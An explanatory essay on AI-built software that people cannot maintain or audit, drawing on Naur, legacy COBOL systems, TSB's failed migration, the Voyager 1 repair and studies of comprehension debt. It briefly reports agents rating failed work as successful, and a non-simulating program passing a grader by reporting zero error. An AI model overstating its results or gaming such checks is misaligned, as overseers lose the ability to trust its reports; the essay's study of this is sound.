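# AI-designed infrastructure that no human can maintain or audit

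## What it takes to maintain or audit a system

AI-designed infrastructure consists of the programs, chips, scientific pipelines and logistics plans that AI systems produce and people come to depend on. Software is the clearest example. Many programmers now type little code themselves. *Agentic Programming* (2026) describes how they instead prompt a language model to write it and then review the results. The model usually works as an agent, using tools to do a job in many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing what fails. Some of what agents build may be too large, too fast-changing or too strange for people to follow. How much that matters depends on what people need to know about a system.

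A program that bills customers for subscriptions has to charge cards, handle declined cards, and adjust the bill when a customer adds a user. *Stripe evals* (Prasad, Mak and Kurse, 2026) tested whether agents could build such programs using Stripe, an online payment processor. It covered 69 scenarios and 14 pairings of a model with the software that drives it. The agents scored 78.1% on average, but only 29.4% when a program had to meet every necessary criterion. The best pairing, GPT-6 Astra with a plugin containing Stripe's own guidance, reached 52.9% on the stricter measure. One agent's program relied on a parameter that Stripe had recently removed.

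A firm that uses one of these programs will need someone who can change it if Stripe retires another parameter next spring or the firm wants to sell gift subscriptions. It also needs someone who can assure its accountants today that the program charges each customer the right amount, exactly once.

Maintaining a system means keeping it working as faults appear and the world around it changes, which includes modifying it. Auditing a system means establishing, without relying on the builder's word, that it does what it should and nothing it should not.

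### Repair without assurance, assurance without repair

Maintaining a system and auditing it are separate abilities in practice, although a person who knows a program well can often do both.

OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic, was maintained but not adequately audited. According to *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019), two-thirds of all web servers used it, and a single developer maintained it until 2014, when a bug nicknamed Heartbleed was found to affect millions of sites. Someone had been able to repair OpenSSL all along, but nobody had established that it was safe to rely on.

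An auditor can sometimes verify a design without knowing why its parts are arranged as they are. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, asked agents to write industrial software from public specifications. One task was a logic synthesizer, a tool that turns the description of a circuit into a netlist, the list of gates and connections that implements it. To grade a netlist, the researchers joined it to the original description, gave both the same inputs and had a solver search for any input that produced different outputs. For a circuit without memory, finding none proves that the netlist matches the description for every possible input.

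That proof is little help to an engineer who must later add a function to the circuit. Normally the engineer would edit the description and run the tool again, but someone who has only the netlist and its proof has no practical way to change the circuit.

Even an automated check should not rely on the builder's own claims. For a fluid-dynamics task, Liu and colleagues' grader took one measure of error from the submitted program's own output. A 134-line program with no simulation grid reported that error as zero and, with one output field renamed, received a full pass.

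People still maintain and audit Stripe's code. Stripe's *Minions*, a two-part engineering post, reports that over 1,300 changes containing no human-written code are merged each week. Each change goes through automated tests, and then a person reviews it. The code moves well over $1 trillion a year, and Stripe says people must build "sophisticated mental models" to change it effectively. What does such a model contain, and could somebody write it down?

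### Naur's program theory

In the classic paper *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge in the programmers' heads, which he called the theory of the program. He considered the program text and documentation secondary.

He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, people have a theory of an activity when they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur listed three things that a programmer with the theory can do and that go beyond anything in the documents:

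1. Explain how the program relates to the part of the world it handles. For each piece of the text, the programmer can name the matter in the world that it corresponds to. For any matter in the world, the programmer can point to its place in the text or explain why it has none.
2. Explain why each part is as it is. The justification may cite design rules or estimates, but somebody had to judge that those rules fitted this case.
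3. Respond constructively to a demand for change, by seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does.

Someone with the theory of the billing program might know that it waits before retrying a declined card because of one bank's rules. They might also see at once that a gift subscription is a free trial with a different payer.

Naur's case against documentation rests mostly on the third ability. He held that nobody can state criteria for the relevant kind of similarity, just as nobody can for the likeness of two faces or two wines. This is a good argument that documents cannot hold the whole theory, but a weaker one that only people can, because machines now recognise faces without anyone having stated the criteria.

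He offered two cases. In the first, group A had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. Group B wanted to extend the language modestly and run the compiler on a different computer. Group A gave group B the annotated program text, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. Although group B was motivated and had this help, in several important instances it proposed patches that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length and would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw the problems immediately and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers then took over the new compiler without group A's guidance. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

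The second case was a system for monitoring industrial production, with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time for several years, since the design stage. They diagnosed faults using what they already knew and the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance on using the system, but they kept running into difficulties that the producer's programmers resolved easily.

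Naur's evidence is anecdotal, some of it second-hand, and includes no measurements. But the compiler case is hard to blame on poor documentation, because the answers were in the documents and group B missed them.

Naur therefore calls a program alive while a team that has its theory stays in control of it, and dead once that team dissolves. A dead program can go on running and producing useful results. Its death becomes apparent only when somebody asks for a modification and nobody can make it intelligently. To revive the program, a new team has to rebuild its theory.

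Naur called reviving a program from its documentation alone "strictly impossible", though he added that new programmers would nearly always have some knowledge of the old team's theory. Even so, he advised attempting revival only in exceptional situations, because it is costly at best and the new theory may differ from the original and so conflict with the program text. He preferred to discard the text and let the new team solve the problem from scratch, which he thought more likely to produce a viable program at no higher cost. He wrote that new programmers who must fit a theory to someone else's text feel torn between loyalty to that text and the theory they are forming themselves.

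Avelino and colleagues studied 1,932 popular open-source projects and found 315 that had lost all their key developers, which is roughly what Naur meant by a program's death. Of those, 128 (41%) survived because new developers took over, usually just one. The researchers also surveyed 33 developers who had taken over such projects. The main barriers they named were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code, rather than difficulty understanding it.

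That is evidence against Naur's pessimism, but weaker evidence than it first seems. The study counted a project as surviving when a newcomer became one of its main authors, even if that person had not recovered the old design. The survey reached only people who succeeded, and most of them had used the software, so they did not start from the documents alone. Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, accepts most of Naur's account but thinks Naur overstated the case for rewriting, at least for large programs.

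Liu and colleagues also gave agents ten pieces of scientific software that no longer ran, some with a core module missing. The strongest model got every one working in at least one attempt. The paper calls this "revival" too, but Naur meant something different by the word. In his terms the programs are still dead, because an agent can get them running without any person learning anything about them.

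Something other than a person might be able to hold the theory. Goedecke points out that an agent's logs are full of what looks like theory-building, as the agent forms a hypothesis about the code, tests it, and revises it. But the agent doesn't retain what it builds and has to start from scratch in every session. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) concludes more strictly that, on Naur's view, carrying the theory remains entirely the programmer's job, because the model does not learn while it works. The paper is more optimistic than Naur about using good prose to pass a theory on.

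Monperrus (2026) argues in *Knowledge as Code* that code is the first medium of knowledge that can check what it holds. His example is a program that computes radiation doses. It contains a constant measured on one treatment machine, and a test that repeats the measurement and fails if the machine has drifted by 2% or more. The test preserves something that a manual would lose. But somebody still has to decide whether a failed test calls for a new constant or a halt to treatment, and that judgement is much closer to what Naur meant.

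### Unstudied, outpaced or incomprehensible

"No human understands this system" can be a modest claim or an extraordinary one.

In its modest version, the claim that no human can maintain or audit a system means that nobody has studied it yet. Vibe coding, in which people prompt for software and deliberately never look at the code, produces such systems. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a more careful example. Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.) Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, and the change added more than a million lines. Separate instances of Claude reviewed the code, a test suite with a million assertions checked its behaviour, and Sumner watched the process and read its outputs for problems. A person who spent five seconds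 on each new line, eight hours a day, would need about 170 days to read them all.

Engineers can still understand the new Bun. Sumner chose a port that closely mirrors the old code, partly so that the team could still maintain it, and anyone who knew the old version should know roughly where things are. They can learn what they don't yet know if someone pays them to spend time reading the code.

People might be able to understand an AI-designed system, but more slowly than it changes. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made the underlying argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He accepted that people can comprehend the elements of any machine's behaviour sooner or later, but argued that this might take longer than the machine's whole operation, or longer than any given number of years. Human criticism therefore "may be ineffective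 until long after it is relevant".

Wiener argued that to prevent a disaster, an operator needs a switch that stops the machine and must also learn in time that it should be used. He compared an operator without that feedback to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they can no longer sense the position of their body. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of a machine has to develop in step with its performance. Twelve years later, Weizenbaum (1972) quoted the passage in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* and judged that the situation it described had already arrived.

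Wiener was thinking of machines that act faster than people can follow, and of checkers programs that learned to beat their own programmers within 10 to 20 hours of play. For software that agents keep rewriting, the relevant speed is how fast the code changes. If a system changes by *c* lines a week and the people responsible for it can absorb *r*, the amount of code they don't know grows by *c* − *r* lines each week, and they never catch up if *c* stays above *r*. At its peak, the Bun rewrite produced about 1,300 lines a minute, roughly a hundred times what someone reading a line every five seconds could manage. Readers can still catch up because that pace was temporary.

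Many firms currently seem to be holding *c* down by making code wait for review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms and found that coding agents created a bottleneck in code review. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent more changes back for revision. The delay is a burden, but it also means that people are still reviewing the code. If firms removed the queue without finding another way to keep up, they would end up with outpaced systems.

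The extraordinary version of the claim is that people could not understand the system however long they had. Neither the billing program nor Bun supports this, and Wiener was inclined to think such a machine impossible, although understanding the elements of a machine's behaviour is less than understanding the whole. Good evidence for the claim would be a capable team failing to understand a frozen copy of a system, even with all the time and tools it wanted. The team would succeed if the system had simply never been studied, or if it normally changed faster than people could study it, though in the second case the frozen copy would be out of date by the time the team understood it.

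### Knowledge spread across a team, and knowledge nobody has

Software has never needed one person who knew everything, because enough shared understanding across the team has always let people change the system safely. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, accepts the objection that no single person ever understood a large system, citing field research from 1988. Naur's account fits this well, since he defines the theory as something a team possesses.

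The retort works against anyone who demands a single all-knowing engineer, but not when the whole team together lacks the answer. Storey saw this happen to students building a product in an entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. Storey dug further and found that nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

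When understanding of a system is distributed, engineers can find someone to answer a question about it. The engineer who handles refunds may know nothing about tax but knows whom to ask. Goedecke observes that every programmer's mental model leaves out detail, such as how the underlying operating system works. This is also a case of distributed understanding, because somebody else maintains the operating system. When understanding is absent, an engineer can ask everyone on the team and still not get an answer.

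Knowledge of a system was often concentrated in a few people long before coding agents arrived. Of the projects that Avelino and colleagues examined, 57% had only one key developer. Storey calls the erosion of a team's shared understanding "cognitive debt". She does not consider it new, since developers have long worked with incomplete knowledge of their systems, but she thinks it can now build up faster and be harder to detect. Developers who write code by hand gain at least a partial understanding of it, even when the code is bad. They can accept an agent's code without gaining that understanding, and the program may work just as well at first.

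Storey reports that some practitioners consider this understanding often unnecessary, because managers have always had to trust team members whose work they could not follow. The comparison holds only partly, because a manager who cannot read the code can usually ask someone who can and who remembers the recent work on it. If agents wrote the billing program and nobody read it, the firm has no such person. It can start a new agent, which will have to work out the program from its code and any surviving notes, much like the programmers who inherited the compiler after group A had gone, though it may well do better than they did.

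## Software that outlived its engineers

Governments and banks already rely on legacy systems, old programs still in use after most of the engineers who built them have retired or died. Many are written in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025), a paper by IBM researchers, cites an estimate that more than 200 billion lines of COBOL still run on mainframes, the large central computers that process payments and records in bulk. For decades, people have been running software they only partly understand, and their experience is the nearest available evidence of how AI-built systems might fare.

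### How a program becomes hard to change

Suppose the subscription billing program were thirty years old. The programmer who made it wait before retrying a declined card retired without writing down that one bank's rules required the delay. Later programmers weren't sure whether the delay still mattered, so they left it alone and worked around it when they added a special case for gift subscriptions. The accounts department built a report that works only because the program happens to list failed payments in a certain order. A programmer who tidies the code now could violate the bank's rules or break the report without knowing about either.

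The British bank TSB told Parliament that fewer and fewer engineers know the old platforms that banks have inherited through mergers. It also said that the systems are so interconnected that a bank cannot be completely sure what a change will do until it tests the change live.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, scored 69 old federal systems in *Information Technology* (2025) and picked out the 11 most in need of modernisation, which were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight of the 11 use outdated languages, and seven run with known security weaknesses. Two Treasury systems, aged 59 and 51, use COBOL and assembly language, which is close to a processor's own instructions, and the supply of people who can support either is shrinking. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of the ten systems on a similar GAO list from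 2019. The 60-year-old system, at the Department of Defense, was on both lists and still had no documented modernisation plan, although the work had reportedly begun.

Keeping these systems is expensive, and nobody seems to know what replacing them would cost. The US tax agency (IRS) has kept business taxpayers' accounts in its Business Master File since 1965. National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* puts the running cost at $332 million a year. The IRS first estimated in 2024 that modernising the file would cost $549 million, but an independent assessment that April put the figure at $1.25 billion, assuming a larger and more complex job. The equivalent file for individuals also dates from the 1960s. GovExec's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024) reports that the agency postponed switching to a new processing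 engine until after the 2025 filing season, at a cost of up to $70 million.

Both files still process the nation's taxes, but so could a program that is dead in Naur's sense.

### The unemployment systems of 2020

American states had to change their unemployment insurance systems quickly in spring 2020. For the rest of that year, weekly claims stayed above the highest figure recorded between 1967 and the start of the pandemic. Congress also made self-employed and gig workers eligible, extended benefits by 13 weeks and raised payments by $600 a week.

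Every state once ran its unemployment benefits on COBOL, and 22 had moved off it by 2020. Navarrete (2026), in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, compared those 22 with the states still using it. In the COBOL states, the share of claims delayed by more than 70 days rose 2.1 percentage points more than in the others, and credit and debit card spending fell 2.8 points more between March and December. Navarrete roughly estimates from the spending gap that the old systems reduced US economic output by at least $40 billion.

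Wisconsin's system had about 8.6 million lines of code, which programmers had extended repeatedly over 50 years. It rejected more than 250,000 claims in 2020, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in earlier years. Staff had to handle each rejection by hand, and the unit responsible grew from 16 people to 140. In June the state was still processing claims from March. Some retired COBOL programmers went back to work for the states, but there weren't enough of them.

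The old code also affected the law. A senior adviser to the House Speaker told Navarrete that policymakers would have liked to raise the share of lost earnings that benefits replaced. Making that change in the states' systems would have badly delayed payments, so Congress added a flat $600 to everyone's benefits, and most recipients received more than they had earned at work.

Navarrete uses COBOL as a marker for an old system and does not show that the language itself was to blame. The COBOL states also leaned Democratic and were more cautious about the virus, which could have reduced spending on its own, so Navarrete adjusts for this using the 2016 vote. Before the pandemic, COBOL states had a smaller share of badly delayed claims than the others, which suggests that the sudden demands mattered more than any general disrepair.

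### TSB's failed move to a new system

Replacing an old system to avoid a crisis can itself cause one. TSB split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds' computer platform. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB a year later and planned to move it to a new British version of Sabadell's own platform, which Sabadell's subsidiary SABIS would build and run.

TSB moved most of its operations over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority described what followed in its *Final Notice* (2022). Online and mobile banking failed, so customers overloaded the phone lines, then queued in branches where the computers were also faltering. TSB could not go back to the Lloyds platform. It received 225,492 complaints within a year, paid £32.7 million in redress, and did not return to normal until 10 December. The regulator fined it £29.75 million.

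The technical faults came mostly from configuration, capacity and coding in the new system, and TSB had no good way to find them in advance. It had agreed to accept configuration documents from SABIS instead of design documents, but configuration documents could not show whether the infrastructure matched the original design. TSB later decided that it didn't need all of them either. That left testing, and TSB cut back a test of its data centres that would probably have exposed one of the main faults. Tech Monitor reported that an independent review also found TSB had no separate environment for performance testing, so engineers had to run limited tests on systems that were already serving customers.

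TSB therefore depended on a new system that it could not properly audit, even though the system's builders were still working on it.

### How engineers repaired Voyager 1

Voyager 1, a space probe that NASA launched in 1977, stopped sending readable data on 14 November 2023, though it was still receiving commands. *Termination Shock* (Roeder, 2024) reports that only about a dozen people still worked on the mission, many part time, and none was a flight-software engineer. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) assembled a repair team from across the laboratory and brought at least two people out of retirement, one of whom had joined the project before launch.

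The team suspected the computer that packages data for transmission. Engineers would normally have loaded a fix into its backup memory, but their predecessors had abandoned that memory in 1981. In early March 2024 the team bypassed the software and wrote directly to the main memory, though they knew from old memos that earlier engineers had feared doing this. The probe sent back a copy of its whole memory without the usual digital markers, and specialists pieced the copy together from the radio signal. The team compared it with one saved before the fault, found that about 3% of the memory was corrupted, and traced the corruption to a single chip.

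NASA (2024) explained that no free space was large enough for all the lost code. Two engineers, Dave Cummings, aged 70, and Armen Arslanian, 28, divided the code into sections, fitted them in elsewhere, and corrected the references to its old location. They had no simulator or debugger, so they checked their work by rereading it repeatedly. Their copy of the source code was a poor scan in which a B could look like an 8. "We were never 100 per cent," Arslanian told Roeder. They sent the first batch on 18 April, and readable engineering data arrived two days later.

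The repair was possible partly because the team had thousands of pages of schematics, memos and handwritten notes, although the archive had gaps. Hackaday's *The Computers of Voyager* (2024) describes a technical paper on the probe's computers that JPL did not have and that the Voyager engineers had never heard of. It also helped that old notes were still accurate for code that had not changed, including one routine the team needed that nobody had touched in more than 30 years.

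The system was also tiny. The computer's memory holds 16 kilobytes, less than the text of Roeder's article. By contrast, reading Wisconsin's unemployment system once, at five seconds per line, would take about 1,500 eight-hour days.

The Voyager team also had time, because the probe's five months of silence interrupted some science but left nobody without money. TSB's incident plans covered only the first 48 hours.

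### Revival from documents, and starting again

The Voyager team had documentation, but it also had retirees and a project manager, Suzanne Dodd, who had first worked on the mission in 1984. Its experience is therefore consistent with Naur's claim that documentation alone cannot revive a program. Dodd takes a similar view, saying that however much people write down, "you can't capture everything that you've learnt."

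The repair counts against a broader pessimism that readers might take from Naur. Arslanian was born nearly two decades after the launch, and Roeder writes that nobody remembered the details of the code, but a mixed team still recovered enough of the program's theory to change it safely.

But the change was narrow, because the relocated code had to do exactly what it had done before. The new demands on the states in 2020 were closer to the kind of change Naur meant, and the states did much worse, even with help from retired programmers.

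Naur's advice to discard the old text and solve the problem afresh, at no higher cost, looks weaker than his diagnosis. The slow progress in GAO's tally, the doubled estimate at the IRS and TSB's lost year all suggest that replacing a large system is slow and risky. This evidence is skewed, because GAO selects the worst cases and TSB adapted an existing platform under an unrealistic timetable. Still, Naur's main example was a compiler, which has a fairly well-defined job. A tax or benefits system has accumulated decades of rules, and a team that starts again has to find out what they are before it can reimplement them.

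### AI as a reader of old code

Language models can read old code far faster than people can, and AI companies now sell them for this purpose. Rosenbaum's *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?* recounts that IBM lost $40 billion in market value when Anthropic promoted Claude Code as a tool for understanding COBOL in early 2026. Investors were reacting to an announcement, so the loss is poor evidence of what the tool can do. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* introduced a test of whether models can move COBOL programs to another language. OpenAI says such work is hard because the documentation is incomplete, the developers have left, and some business rules survive only in the code.

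In outside tests, models do this kind of work well but imperfectly. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) measured how well models rewrite working programs in a new language. In late October, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 69.83% across all the languages tested. Vals AI has since replaced that version of the test.

In *LegacyCodeBench*, Nikita and Thiyagarajan M (2026) tested how well models explain code rather than translate it. They had models document 200 real COBOL programs, extracted the claims each document made about a program's behaviour, and ran the original program to check them. Kalmantic Labs, where both authors work, reported overall scores of 86% to 92%. The general-purpose models in the test were older ones such as GPT-4o.

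Whether 90% accuracy is good enough depends on the job. Rosenbaum, whose company Swimm sells a competing product, argues that a firm replacing a system needs to get every business rule right. At 90% accuracy, a benefits system with 1,000 rules would end up with 100 wrong ones, and nobody would know which they were. The model may not be able to identify them either. In *Legacy-Bench*, a test by another vendor, Factory, agents working on old code assessed their work as successful in 97% of their failures. Newer models have since beaten the scores in that test, but the problem matters to anyone who plans to rely on an agent's own account of its work.

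Most of these tests are also easier than working on production systems. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) evaluated models on single-file programs. Practitioners pointed out that production systems depend on copybooks, which are data definitions shared by many programs, and on other links between files. A model can analyze one program perfectly and still miss the accounts report that depends on that program's output. The paper recommends assistive tools over fully automated ones.

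Results from users are scarcer. APIS IT, a Croatian public IT provider, used an IBM assistant called Bob to document mainframe jobs from the early 1990s that had little or no documentation. IBM's *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026) reports that the work went ten times faster and that operators verified the documents as 100% accurate. Both figures come from IBM, which sells Bob. Even if they are right, APIS IT had the advantage of operators who could still check what the model wrote. An organisation whose operators have left will have to check the documents against the running program, as Nikita and Thiyagarajan M did.

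At APIS IT, people ended up with the recovered understanding, at least on paper and in their own language. Translating code can leave people without that understanding. *SEDCoT* (2026) points out that correctness would matter most if people could run translated code and forget about it, but that readability matters more once somebody has to maintain it. Language models help because they produce more natural code than older rule-based translators.

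People still have to read that code, though, and some firms plan to do little reading. According to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026), the network equipment maker Cisco has given a single engineer an unlimited AI budget to replace nearly all its legacy code within two years. This is still only a plan, but if it succeeds, few people at Cisco may know how the new code works, because one or two engineers can hardly study that much of it.

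None of these tests measures whether a person who has read a model's explanation can then change the system correctly. The explanation also can't include knowledge that nobody wrote down. For example, it could cover the billing program's three-day wait before retrying a card, but not the fact that a particular bank had demanded the delay.

### How far the comparison with AI-built code holds

Somebody once understood each of these old systems, so JPL and the state governments could call retirees. If agents build a program and nobody studies it, its owners will have no such person to call. This difference shrinks as a legacy system ages, because a 60-year-old program has few living authors and its owners must work mostly from what those authors left behind.

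The difference in speed is much greater. Wisconsin's 8.6 million lines built up at an average of about 3,300 a week, few enough for one person to read in an afternoon. The rewrite of Bun added over a million lines in 11 days. At that pace, agents would take about three months to produce as much code as Wisconsin's entire system.

Unfamiliarity, however, may be a bigger problem with old code than with code written by AI. Cummings and Arslanian worked in an assembly language that has no name, for a computer unlike any other, and both GAO and Navarrete describe a shortage of people who know COBOL. AI agents usually write in popular modern languages and follow common conventions, so a firm can at least hire people able to read its AI-built program.

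Legacy systems are also easier to repair because they change slowly. JPL could use notes from decades earlier because parts of the code had not changed. If agents rewrite a program every few weeks, an archive soon describes a version that no longer exists. The owners could leave the program alone, but conditions would still change, as they did for the state unemployment systems.

Young systems are easier to replace in one respect. Other programs come to depend on a legacy system's quirks over decades, and they have had little time to do so with an AI-built program from last year. Replacing that program will probably never be cheaper than it is now.

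Owners of a program written by an AI agent can also question its builder, which the owners of most legacy systems cannot do. But the agent will not remember writing the program, so this helps less than it might seem. A builder's answers also cannot replace an audit. Before TSB's migration, SABIS supplied a letter and suppliers' confirmations that the platform was ready. The regulator later found that these were partly statements of good intention or expectation, and all but one came with a list of unfinished tasks or tests.

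An agent's notes are more valuable if it writes them while it works. JPL's engineers learned from old memos which operations their predecessors had considered dangerous, and they could not have learned that from the code. An agent could just as easily record that it added a delay because a certain bank rejects early retries. Its owners have to ask for that record during the work, because a later agent reading the code will find the delay but not the reason for it.

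## How developers lose track of code that AI writes

Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, its agent Claude Code wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure and reports others from 20 interviews with people who build coding agents, most of them at large technology companies. One interviewee's organisation went from about four million lines of AI-generated code a year to a projected fifteen million a month, roughly a 45-fold increase. Another interviewee, with over 16 years in the industry, had not written a line in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines. That is about 3,800 lines a week, more than Wisconsin's whole unemployment system gained in an average week.

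People who build coding agents probably use them more than most programmers do. These figures also measure who typed the code, not who understands it. A company could let agents write 80% of its code and still have engineers study every change.

Comprehension debt is the gap between how well a team understands a system and how well it needs to understand it to do its work. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), which uses Storey's term "cognitive debt", includes future work as well as present work in the definition. So a team can have a large debt on a billing program that nobody needs to change this month, but it has almost none on a prototype it will throw away on Friday, even if nobody has read the code.

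### How generation separates code from understanding

A programmer who adds gift subscriptions to the billing program by hand has to find the code that determines whom to charge, and work out what happens when the recipient already has an account or the giver asks for a refund halfway through the year. The first attempt probably fails, and the programmer has to find out why. By the time the feature works, the programmer knows that part of the program well, without having set aside time to learn it.

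An agent can do all of that work and hand over the finished feature. Storey argues that the developer then loses knowledge of the code and is also left with an outdated understanding of the problem. Developers normally use what they learn about the problem to correct their understanding of the program, and vice versa, but this stops when the AI builds the solution.

Reviewing the agent's code could make up for some of this, but many teams can't keep up. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that "people have started to give up." Another described a backlog of changes waiting for review, like the queues that Chen and Stratton found across hundreds of firms.

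The code can also be needlessly hard to read. Interviewees complained that agents avoid reorganising existing code, even their own, and instead add more conditions to blocks that are already long. One interviewee found the same thousand lines in two places, beside an unused function. The agent had never removed the old version, so a reader had to understand both.

Developers' confusion about their code used to show up as broken software, which forced someone to re-examine the code. An AI agent's code usually runs and passes its tests, so nothing forces anyone to re-examine it. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, and found many descriptions of teams that noticed they no longer understood their code only when they had to change it or deal with a failure.

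Developers who take on this debt sometimes know about it long before their organisation does. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees spoke of "a landmine in the AI-generated code" that might eventually explode, and said there was no choice but to keep moving forward.

The articles show what worries practitioners but not how common the problem is, because people who have lost track of their code have more reason to write about it than people who haven't. Many of the articles also respond to a post by Storey, who co-wrote the review.

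Another interviewee thought the worry would pass, as it did with compilers. Programmers at first distrusted compilers and checked the machine code they produced, but most later stopped looking at it.

Ignoring AI-written code is like ignoring machine code only up to a point. Programmers who ignore machine code still maintain the source code, which determines what the program does. A request to an AI agent to add gift subscriptions determines much less. The agent has to decide how to handle refunds, and it may decide differently if someone makes the same request tomorrow. Often its decisions are recorded only in the code. People could safely stop reading the code if they had a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, that was complete enough to replace it, but few requests to an agent come close to that.

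### Storey's three debts

Storey describes three kinds of debt that a software team can accumulate. Cognitive debt is the loss of shared understanding. Technical debt consists of shortcuts and clutter in the code that make later changes harder. Intent debt is a lack of written goals, constraints and reasons, which both people and agents need to change a system safely.

Each debt can add to the others. Suppose the firm has promised a regulator that it will delete customers' addresses after 90 days, and an agent builds the deletion into the billing program. Nobody records the promise, which creates intent debt. Because nothing explains the deletion, a developer who joins later mistakes it for routine housekeeping, and the team understands the program less well. The developer then needs old addresses for an annual tax report, so they save a second copy elsewhere.

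That copy is technical debt, and it also breaks the promise. The next developer finds two sets of addresses and can't tell which one the program relies on, so the program is harder to understand. By this stage nobody on the team could write an accurate description of how the program is meant to handle addresses, which adds to the intent debt.

Storey expects AI to change the balance between the three kinds of debt. Agents are good at tidying code and writing tests, so technical debt may fall while the other two rise. If so, tidy code will become a poor sign that a system is healthy. Engineers already tend to blame messy code for problems caused by missing knowledge, as Storey's students did.

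Intent debt may be the hardest kind to fix. A team can clean up its code years later, but Storey warns that it may never recover a reason that nobody wrote down, such as the bank's rule behind the billing program's retry delay.

The model is useful mainly for distinguishing problems that need different remedies. Storey supports it with earlier research and the experience of one student team, but does not measure how much each debt worsens the others.

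### Measuring the gap

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how well people could find faults in code they had written, code they had generated and code they had never seen. Their 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers. Each received three short Java tasks: removing the line break at the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant wrote one program by hand, produced another with a chatbot's help, and only read the description of the third.

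The researchers did not mention that a test of understanding would follow. They also waited until participants had read a task before telling them whether they could use the chatbot, so that nobody would read less carefully because they expected help. Both finished programs had to pass the researchers' tests. Participants then had to find errors that the experimenter had planted, such as a reversed condition or a number that was off by one. There were four in each program and five in a ready-made solution to the third task.

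Participants found 88.5% of the errors in their own code, 80% in the code they had generated and 66.9% in the unseen code. The paper's summary gives the difference between their own and generated code as 11%, a relative figure equivalent to 8.5 percentage points. Participants spent about two minutes searching their own program, 20% less than on the generated one, and just over four minutes on the unseen one.

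Oertel and colleagues combined speed and success into one measure, the time taken per error found, and adjusted it for the task, its order and the person's experience. The adjusted time was 32.5 seconds for people's own code, 41.6 for generated code and 87.2 for unseen code. The difference between own and generated code was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043, against the usual threshold of 0.05), while the difference between generated and unseen code was much clearer (p < 0.001). People evidently learn quite a lot about generated code by prompting a chatbot and fitting its answers together.

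The chatbot cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, and the later search for errors took only 30 seconds longer. But people missed one error in five in generated code, compared with about one in nine in their own. They didn't make up for their weaker understanding by checking more. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. "Tests pass, zap, done," one said. "That's a problem for my future self." Screen recordings also showed no obvious difference in how participants tested the two programs.

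Participants' advantage with code they had written themselves came partly from remembering it. They said they spotted 59% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in generated code. Memory of exact lines probably fades within months, while knowing why a program works as it does may last longer. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

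The programs were also tiny. Each task required a single method (a named block of code that does one job), which participants could read in a couple of minutes. Three participants saw little or no difference in their understanding of programs this small but expected a difference in larger ones.

The chatbot also ran a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode turned off. When the researchers gave it only the description of the grades task, its first attempt failed all ten times. Participants therefore had to correct it, and probably learned something by doing so. A stronger model would give them fewer chances to learn this way, although its code might also be closer to what people expect and so easier to follow.

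In an unplanned analysis, Oertel and colleagues measured how much of each generated program came straight from the chatbot, and how much of people's prompts they had copied from the task description. People who scored high on either measure took longer to find each error, and those who scored high on both were slower still. Heavy reliance might prevent learning, or people who were less skilled or less interested might have relied on the chatbot more.

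### Agents, new tools and a study that found no gap

Coding agents edit files themselves, so they leave people with less to do than chatbots do. For *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent. The other half had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The study therefore compares two ways of using AI.

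The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements than those with the chatbot. They then answered 12 questions about their own code without seeing it, apart from any snippets in the questions. They scored much lower than the chatbot group, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Novices with the agent produced code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less.

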